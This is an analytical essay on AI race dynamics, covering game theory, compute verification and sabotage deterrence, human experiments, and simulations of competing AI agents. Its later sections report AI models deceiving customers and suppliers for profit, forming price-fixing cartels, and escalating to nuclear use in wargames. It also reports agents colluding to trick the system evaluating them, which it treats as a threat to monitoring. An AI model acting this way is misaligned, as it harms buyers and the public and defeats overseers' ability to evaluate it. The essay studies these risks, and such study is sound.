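Fudenberg and Koh suggest something like this for companies. Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, would work inside each firm and track its unreleased models, which would shorten or remove the deployment lag. Faster news can also backfire. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* that it can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first, and it can also panic a laggard into deploying. To prevent the panic, Tan suggests combining verification with sharing the prize. If the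 prize is 50 and the follower's share is 40%, the laggard expects to lose 6 by deploying first and only 4 by letting the leader deploy first.

### What inspectors would have to find

Verification is harder between countries. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but a trained AI model is a file that is easy to copy, so most proposals for an international limit would track the equipment needed to train a model.

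Chips are the easiest part to count, because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner claimed. They would still have to find the chips sold before the agreement and any that smugglers had diverted. Satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centres. It is much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are working on, so that inspectors could compare the copies with the developer's account of its training runs.

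A treaty violation could be small enough to hide. If a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the limit in about a month, since each chip, introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A violator with 10,000 hidden chips would need less than ten months, and its site would use about 14 megawatts, little enough to pass for an ordinary data centre. Training methods also improve, so the same limit would allow more capable models every year.

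*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest recent assessments and covers work using thousands of advanced chips. It identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify an agreement by combining these methods, but many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from a University of Pennsylvania research centre, is more sceptical, arguing that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly.

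Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In the repeated game above, if there is a 90% chance of another round, a 6% chance of catching a cheat in each round is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance of another round is 50%, inspectors need to catch half of all cheats in the first round. Verification that is adequate while AGI is many years away may therefore be too weak when it is close, which is a good reason to start early. The calculation ignores false alarms, though. Two countries that promised to race forever after any accusation would probably end up racing by mistake, so a real treaty would need milder penalties.

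### Threatening to destroy the project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a deterrent that needs no treaty. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. It would allow the retaliation that Tan thinks AGI rules out, because the state would attack before its rival had a working system.

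Tan's numbers can be used to estimate how reliable sabotage must be to deter a project. With a prize of 50 and no sharing, a player that deploys while its rival waits expects to gain 10, but it loses its investment of 10 if sabotage succeeds. The project therefore has a negative expected payoff if the chance of successful sabotage is above 50%. With a prize of 100, that threshold rises to 83%, so the deterrent weakens as AGI becomes more valuable.

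The threat is also credible up to a point. A successful attack saves the attacker an expected loss of 20, the follower's share of the danger. But even an attack that is sure to succeed isn't worth it if it has more than a one in five chance of starting a war as bad as the AI catastrophe. The risk of such a war is a serious worry between nuclear powers.

Sabotage also still requires verification. The attacker has to know where the project is and how close it is to finishing, and it may attack on a false alarm. A country that expects an attack has a strong reason to bury or scatter its data centres, which would make compliance with an agreement harder to inspect.

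### Enforcement as a danger of its own

The main objection is that an authority strong enough to stop a race might do lasting harm. Among companies, the danger is a cartel. To coordinate their pace, they have to agree on a speed, monitor one another's progress and punish whoever breaks the agreement, and price-fixing requires the same abilities. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts tend to undermine cartels. Inspectors who made it harder to cheat on safety could easily help companies collude too.

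Some scholars in the Perry World House collection propose an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't show whether such an arrangement would benefit the public, because it measures success by the firms' profits and doesn't include customers.

In 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz both warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Horowitz's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he has an interest in the outcome, but so do the large companies that ask for regulation. The objection is strongest against mergers and expensive licences. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, having fewer competitors helps make the race safer, so drafting the rules better wouldn't remove the advantage to incumbents. A limit that applies only to the most advanced systems is less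 open to this criticism because it restrains the leaders and lets others catch up, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium the leader gives up its whole lead.

The power of governments is a larger worry. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and suggests that sooner or later someone may draw a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If small groups could cause the devastation, preventing it would take extremely effective policing, and he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. If the danger came from states with bad incentives, preventing it would take global governance strong enough to bind them. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could lead to a permanent tyranny. He says that safety might require them, but that this doesn't settle whether to build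 them.

A limit on AI is easier to enforce when few people control the technology. As long as training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, the limit has to bind only a few governments and companies, and inspectors don't need to check anyone else's computers. If computing becomes so cheap that control of AI spreads widely, as *Driven to Extinction* predicts, enforcing a limit would mean monitoring nearly everybody.

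Defenders of enforcement can reply that racing also concentrates power. In a winner-takes-all race, one state or company ends up dominating the rest. Whoever controlled the winning system would also have enormous power over their own country, and a rushed, secret project would have given the public no say in this. The objection should therefore count only the risk of tyranny that enforcement adds. Suppose enforcement cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction should accept enforcement unless it adds more than 30 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. If they think the two are equally bad, the limit is 15 points. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, so the reply weakens the objection but doesn't refute it.

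The danger also depends on who enforces the rules. Alexander's "gardener" would suppress all competition permanently. An agreement among several governments, each with its own inspectors and free to withdraw, gives nobody that much power, and Baker and colleagues want safeguards against abuse built into the verification. But the freedom to withdraw, which protects governments if the agreement becomes oppressive, also lets them leave to race. A long notice period might help, since the others could prepare a response before the departing government got ahead, but they might have no way to make it wait.

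## Experiments with people in races and shared-risk games

The players in all these models choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. Real people often don't, so researchers have had volunteers race or cooperate in games for small sums of money, and have asked officials and AI specialists to act out an AI race in tabletop exercises. Some of the volunteers held back when racing would have earned them more, but others failed to cooperate when cooperation would have benefited them all.

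### A race between pairs

The study closest to an AI race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026). They recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each person to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Every race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

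Unsafe moves were risky only for players who won or tied, because they could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

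The table shows the average points a player could expect from making the same move in every round. The last column shows how often people actually played unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Actual unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
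| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

In the 10% group, always playing unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, and both players earn slightly more when both play unsafe than when both play safe. In the other groups, if players stick to one kind of move, the race is an assurance game, in which each does best by matching the rival. But a single unsafe move against a rival who makes none is enough to finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group.

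Fernández Domingos and Han recorded their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they raced. Both predictions failed. People behaved almost identically in the two groups, even though a winner who played unsafe 56% of the time had about a one in three chance of losing everything in the 60% group and an even chance in the 90% group.

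The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members played unsafe more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in play was not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics. Even in the 10% group, more than a third of moves were safe, although a player who cared only about points had little reason to make any safe moves. That counts against the assumption that people defect whenever they can gain by it, unless many of the players misunderstood the game despite all having passed a comprehension test.

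After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other predictors of unsafe play and found that the best was the rival's last move. In one analysis, an unsafe move by the rival would raise an even chance of an unsafe reply to about 70%. People whose first move was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe moves later, and people who were behind seemed to take more risks than people who were ahead.

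The paper's title overstates that last finding. The effect of falling behind was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The evidence that people copy their rivals is stronger, though it narrowly missed significance when the analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. If people do copy their rivals, that is only partly bad news, because they presumably copy safe moves too. The threats that support pacing in the repeated games depend on this kind of response.

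The experiment can't show how people act when the danger is shared. A player who let a reckless rival win lost the prize but was in no danger from the rival's technology. In Tan's model, the follower suffers the catastrophe too, which is why waiting looks so unattractive. Shared danger might make people race harder because holding back no longer protects them, or it might make them hold back because they see that both are at risk. The players also couldn't talk to each other, so nobody could propose a truce. And since every player had a rival, the study can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition.

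### When everyone bears the loss

Most experiments on shared danger have used games about climate change. An early one, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, everyone chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, they kept whatever money they had left. If it didn't, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the version, that they all lost it.

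About half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, compared with one in ten at 50% and none at 10%. The payoffs make the low rates understandable. A player who paid an equal share would keep €20. If nobody paid anything, each could expect to keep €36 at 10% risk, €20 at 50%, and only €4 at 90%. A greater shared danger made people more cooperative, as Fudenberg and Koh's models would suggest, whereas the private danger in the race experiment made little difference. The two games differ in too many other ways to conclude that sharing the danger explains the different results.

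The failures at 90% are more worrying, because each player could expect to keep five times as much money if the group reached the target as if nobody paid. But no player could reach it alone, so anyone who expected the others not to pay had no reason to pay either. This is an assurance game with six players, and about half of the groups missed the target. Unequal wealth adds another difficulty. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version with starting sums between €20 and €60, and found that players shared the effort unfairly.

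### Not knowing where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, but AI developers don't know what level of capability would be catastrophic or how much safety work would prevent a catastrophe. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty in an experiment that Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe in detail in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

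Barrett and Dannenberg put people in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The other groups knew only a range, within which every value was equally likely.

An expensive chip therefore cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 came back. Whether it was worth buying depended on how much it reduced the buyer's own expected loss:

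| Threshold | Expected loss to a player from buying one chip fewer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | About €1.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | About €0.75 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | About €0.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | About €0.15 | 0% |

When the threshold is known and a group is contributing exactly enough chips to reach it, a player who holds one back brings disaster on everyone, including themselves. If the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160, one missing chip adds only about a one in twenty chance of disaster, and keeping the €0.95 is worth more to the player than avoiding that added risk. If everyone reasons this way, the group falls far short of the threshold.

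In the third version, a group that bought 160 chips would have been completely safe, and each player would have finished with about €32 if they shared the cost equally, compared with €16 if the group bought nothing. Yet no group avoided the loss. This is probably the best laboratory evidence for the weak form of the inevitability thesis, because ordinary people reached a lose-lose outcome even though they knew the size of the loss and agreed about it. The players also knew the range in which the danger point lay, and nobody can place the dangerous level of AI capability in nearly so narrow a range.

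A warning might help if it came in time. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people in groups of six, playing a version of Milinski's game in which the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the more precise warning increased cooperation, but it didn't reliably prevent the loss. An AI accident could frighten everyone without showing nearly as precisely where the danger begins.

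Uncertainty about the threshold also weakened promises. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, groups in this kind of experiment mostly pay what they pledged when they know the threshold. When they don't know it, they pledge less than they say the group needs, and then pay less than they pledged.

### Talk and punishment

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published the classic experiments on talk and punishment in 1992. Groups of eight shared a resource that became less profitable the more heavily they used it. Groups that could neither talk nor fine each other badly overused it. Groups did much better when they could talk face to face between rounds, although nobody could enforce their agreements. Talk helped less when players had more money to invest and so more to gain by cheating. Fines without talk achieved little because the cost of imposing them used up much of the gain.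 Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, and very few of their members cheated.

This casts some doubt on premise 4, the claim that rivals can't make an agreement hold. Promises that nobody could enforce changed what players did, though in theory they shouldn't affect a selfish player in such a game.

Talk can also help a group recover from a bad start. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which software made three members of each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing and so stayed richer. Without talk, the richer players continued to pay much less than the others. When players could announce what they intended to pay, the richer ones signalled that they would make up the difference, and groups avoided the loss far more often. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*,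 talk had no effect on committed free riders, but it helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group was behind.

That last result may not carry over to AI. In a climate game, generous players can pay more to cover for a free rider, but a careful AI developer can't cancel out the danger from a reckless one by being twice as careful. Communication wasn't enough for Barrett and Dannenberg's groups either, since all of them exchanged proposals and pledges before buying any chips.

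### Acting out an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as large technology companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version, which its designers had already run 30 times. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

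Most games had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. The rest were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. At least 39 games included someone working in or training for AI development or governance.

Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a final roll usually determines whether it is safe.

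Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe the results in words, so there is no simple tally of racing versus coordination. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one party secretly broke it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team ever accepted.

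Games often ended better when players paused before reaching the most advanced systems, or when governments cooperated effectively. The facilitators came to think that a deal should guarantee each government's independence whoever wins. Like Tan's proposal to share the prize, this would give each side less reason to attack, because it could survive coming second.

These games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper, and they completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They deliberately made AI progress fast and wrote the rules so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports on a session in Paris where 12 players raced until one team deployed a system that wiped out humanity. Gruetzemacher, who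 moderated it, told the magazine that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things could go wrong. That is a reasonable aim for a lesson, but it means the game can't also be a neutral test.

The refusal to delay deployment is the most striking result, and the way the game ends may partly explain it. A team that waits on the last turn doesn't win, and players who deploy never have to live with the consequences. As in any repeated game with a known last round, nobody can punish them afterwards.

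### From volunteers to companies and governments

The success rates in these experiments are very weak evidence of how often companies or governments would cooperate. The online racers played for £2 and had two minutes for each decision, while governments can take months, hire inspectors and sign treaties. But investors may replace a chief executive who is cautious, a risk the volunteers didn't face. The people who run AI companies also chose to enter the race, so they may be keener to win than the average volunteer. Larger stakes could strengthen either fear or temptation.

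Comparisons between versions of the same experiment are more useful, because the volunteers are similar and only the rules change. In several experiments, knowing where the danger began made a large difference, and so did being able to talk to each other. A government that wanted a pause could reasonably conclude that it should agree on a precise limit, such as an amount of computing power, even if nobody knows whether the danger begins exactly there. A clear limit lets each side see whether it has kept the agreement, but it doesn't make a country afraid of going slightly over.

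A better test would be a race in which one player's unsafe moves could ruin both. Some pairs would be able to talk and inspect each other's choices, others wouldn't, and some people would develop the technology alone. If the pairs that could talk and inspect still made unsafe moves most of the time, and the people working alone didn't, that would be real support for the weak form of the thesis. If talking and inspection usually stopped the race between strangers, defenders of the thesis would have to explain why the same measures wouldn't work for companies and governments. Either result would matter less if AI agents made more of the decisions, since they may not compete as people do.

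## AI agents in competition: simulations and live markets

Companies already use AI agents to write advertisements, negotiate with suppliers and set prices. These agents might compete more ruthlessly than people, since they may lack the scruples that made some volunteers hold back. They might also cooperate more easily, because they can talk constantly and, in principle, read each other's code. Researchers have tested whether competition makes AI systems behave worse, and whether groups of agents do better or worse than groups of people.

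### Training models to win an audience

The best-known evidence that competition corrupts AI systems is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), whose title comes from Alexander's essay. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronic goods, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news article, the model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, who chose between the messages. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred. The other also taught it to predict what the audience would say about both messages.

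El and Zou report that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests between the trained model and its untrained version. A 7.5% gain therefore means the trained model won 57.5% of the contests. The increases in dishonesty are percentages of starting rates that were low. The first two pairs also mix results from different training methods or models. For example, Llama gained the 4.9% in votes, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation was Qwen's, and Qwen gained only 2.4%.

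The table keeps each model's results together, using the second training method throughout:

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
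| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The sales result for Llama is weak. The increase was about three misleading pitches per thousand, which is smaller than the differences among three separate checks of the untrained model's pitches. Qwen's social media disinformation nearly tripled, too large an increase to be noise. But Llama's fell by more than a quarter, even though it also got better at winning attention.

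El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased by almost a fifth on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer. The education company DeepLearning.AI objects in its commentary *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* that a few simulated personas are a poor substitute for a large public. A further test partly answers this, since real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the model had learned to persuade people, but not that its false claims were what persuaded them. The model once made up the claim that a watch case was silicone. A real buyer could find out and return it, and El and Zou accept that real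 users might penalise fabrication in a way that simulated ones don't.

The study also lacks a comparison with a model that had no rival. The competing messages were two drafts by the same model, and a monopolist that trained its model to please customers might well get the same falsehoods. So the study is reasonable evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful, even one told to stick to the facts. Competition matters because it gives companies a reason to train models this way.

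### When honesty costs money

Other researchers have let agents trade against each other. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), where agents invest in internet memes, the ethical agents earned more overall, but penalties did not deter the others, which kept choosing harmful memes at a high rate after moderators had removed one.

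*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a simulation of online shopping, offers the clearest sign that competition in particular erodes honesty. It combined a reputation system with warrants, a kind of guarantee for sellers' claims. This nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced higher fees or a debt crisis, but in a price war deception returned to about the level found with reputation scores alone. If that result holds up elsewhere, rules that keep struggling sellers honest may not be enough when a rival is undercutting them.

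The company Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run a simulated vending machine business for a year. It found that several of Anthropic's Claude models deceived people to make money. Its report *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not, and that it earned much less than its predecessors. Opus 4.8 also fell for scam suppliers, as much weaker models do, so poor judgement rather than honesty may explain its lower earnings. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that deception had returned in a later model, Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote. The simulated market was much the same for both models, so how developers train a model apparently matters a great deal too.

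### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that tests whether AI agents can share a resource without destroying it. In one version, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills completely. If each takes 12, the lake holds 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents empty it.

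Most of the models, which are now old, destroyed the shared resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, made it last the full year in 53% of runs, but in only 33% when a selfish newcomer joined. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

Bad arithmetic probably explains much of this failure. Groups lasted significantly longer when the researchers told each agent what would happen if everyone did as it did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that this instruction also told the agents how much they could take before the stock shrank. Better models should be able to work out that limit themselves, but an agent that knows the limit can still exceed it, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*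 (2025) found that generosity can fail too, because agents told to be altruistic sometimes harvested too little and starved when resources were plentiful.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran a similar game with four agents and newer models. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both preserved the resource in every run, although GPT-4o had managed only 53% in GovSim. The different rules probably explain GPT-4o's improvement. Each of Borah's agents received a quarter of what was left in the pool each round, so taking one more unit gained an agent 1 but reduced its own share by 0.75. In GovSim, agents get nothing that month for fish they leave in the lake, so the temptation to take them is much greater.

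Borah then made one of the four agents a "king" that saw what the other three had taken and could take everything that remained. No group of GPT-5 agents survived under a king, though all had survived when the agents were equals. Across the six models in Borah's main table, survival rates fell by an average of 77%, and by 87% when the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

All four agents were copies of the same model, so the king was no greedier by nature than its subjects. That supports writers who blame the structure of competition rather than bad actors. It also suggests what might happen if one AI developer got so far ahead that nobody could punish it. But the structure didn't decide everything, because GPT-4o groups survived every run under a king that couldn't lie. In the run Borah shows in detail, the king took very little until the last round, when it took a large share.

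### One word before choosing

Agents cooperate much better when they can talk, provided the game is of the right kind. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) describes a four-player stag hunt. If everyone hunts the stag, each player gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 and the stag hunters get nothing. A player should hunt the stag only if it thinks the chance that all three others will is above 30%, which means about 67% confidence in each of them.

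Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different language models play a stag hunt. When the agents couldn't communicate, none of them cooperated. When each could first send the group a single non-binding word, the cooperation rate was 96.7%.

Talk was much less useful when agents could gain by cheating. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's games, agents put tokens into a common pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6, and could pay to punish one another. If the four players share the pot equally, as is usual in such games, each token returns only 0.4 to the agent that contributed it. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 because agents that announced good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, talk brought contributions to 100% and payoffs rose slightly. With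 equal shares, however, each token then returns 1 to its contributor, so an agent gains nothing by withholding it.

Talking helped AI agents in an assurance game but made them poorer in something close to a prisoner's dilemma. People did better in Ostrom's experiments, where talking helped them even though they could gain by cheating. The games are too different to tell how much better.

Madmoun and Lahlou also found that agents could learn to be pessimistic about cooperation. Some groups first played short games in which defecting was the rational choice, and another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote lessons for them based on the results. These agents then played a longer game and earned 27% less than agents with no training. One reasoned that mutual defection would dominate anyway, so it should defect from the first round. When the researchers replaced the lessons with generic advice, such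 as considering the options carefully, the agents earned more than the untrained ones. This is a small experimental example of how expecting a race can help cause one, though governments have more information to draw on than these agents had.

### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model surrendered. On its face, this counts against the hope that fear of catastrophe will restrain AI systems.

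The scenarios strongly encourage escalation, though. In one, the model reads that it has 20 turns, that defeat will mean the end of its nation's independence and the execution or imprisonment of its leaders, and that "all options must be considered". People with the same instructions might escalate too. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found broad agreement, although the models could be more aggressive. Without experts playing Payne's scenarios, it is hard to tell how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the scenarios.

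### Agents that read each other's code

Premise 4 is that rivals can't make binding promises to each other. Computer programs might be able to, because a program's code can show a rival exactly what it will do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If two players both submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching, because any change makes the other side defect.

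That arrangement is fragile, since an extra space in the code would end it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch and colleagues, 2022) studies programs that instead look for proofs about each other. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate even though each needs a proof about the other. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, each copy would find it and cooperate, so what it proved would be true. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true" can also prove the claim itself. The proof therefore exists, and both copies cooperate as long as they search far enough.

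Language models can now write programs for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents play repeatedly and rewrite their programs each time after reading the rival's last one. Agents told to deceive tried misleading code but did not do much better than their opponents. In a separate test, the best model correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. That is impressive, but verifying an arms treaty would require an error rate below 12%.

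AI developers would face further difficulties, because nobody can yet read the billions of numbers inside a language model the way one reads a short program, and a company would also have to prove that the code it had revealed was the code it was running. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied agents with only partial information about each other and found that more information led to more cooperation. But greater openness isn't always beneficial. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes earlier work in which the ability to simulate a rival made new threats possible and left players worse off.

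Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation as the danger. Some safety methods use one AI system to monitor another or argue against it, and these methods fail if the two work together. To show how readily agents cooperate, the researchers cite reports on the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others, as part of a joint effort to trick the system that was evaluating them. Agents like these might be very good at keeping an agreement to pace, but they might be equally good at colluding against the people who deployed them.

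### How pricing algorithms learn to collude

Buyers have the same problem when sellers cooperate. Sellers all lose in a price war and can avoid one by colluding, but their customers then pay higher prices. American law bans agreements to fix prices. It generally allows tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement by watching each other and not undercutting. People find tacit collusion difficult, especially when there are more than two or three sellers.

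In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple algorithms could learn it by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table of how valuable each price seems in each situation, where the situation here is the prices that both sellers charged last time. After each round, it updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best value in the new situation)

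The learning rate *α* determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and *δ* is the weight the algorithm gives to future rewards. The algorithm first tries many prices at random, then settles on those that have worked best.

The formula contains no term for collusion, but the algorithm can learn that undercutting affects later profits. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round at a high price and 6 at a low one, and a seller that undercuts alone earns 15. If the rival doesn't respond, undercutting is well worth it. If the rival responds with three rounds of low prices, the undercutter earns 15 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 33 over four rounds, less than the 40 it would have earned had both sellers kept their prices high.

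Calvano's algorithms learned to punish price cuts temporarily. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own, and over the next few rounds both returned to the old level. With two sellers, the algorithms captured about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, and with four sellers they still captured more than half. The same threat of punishment supports pacing in the repeated games, and the algorithms learned to use it without being able to send each other messages.

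These algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, half a million rounds would take more than a thousand years, though a company could train its algorithm in a simulation first. The result also depends on how the algorithm learns. In 2022 John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices ended up close to competitive levels when algorithms also considered what they would have earned at other prices.

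Language models don't need such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing sellers. The agents soon charged well above the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions had a large effect. Agents charged less when reminded that a lower price usually brings more sales, and agents with higher prices often wrote about wanting to avoid a price war. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market among themselves.

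In 2021, Tobias Werner directly compared people with Q-learning algorithms by having both set prices in the same simulated market. He found that markets could become more collusive when algorithms replaced people. If so, AI agents are better than people at avoiding price competition that hurts all the sellers, which leaves the public worse off.

### Cartels in the vending business

More recent agents can email each other, trade and send money in a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending test. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in that test. Fable 5 was later the only model to propose collusion in a contest with two other models, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

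In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed in a vending simulation against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements. Both articles report an average balance of $11,182 for Opus 5, but according to TechFeed, this figure came from the test without competitors. In the contest, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000.

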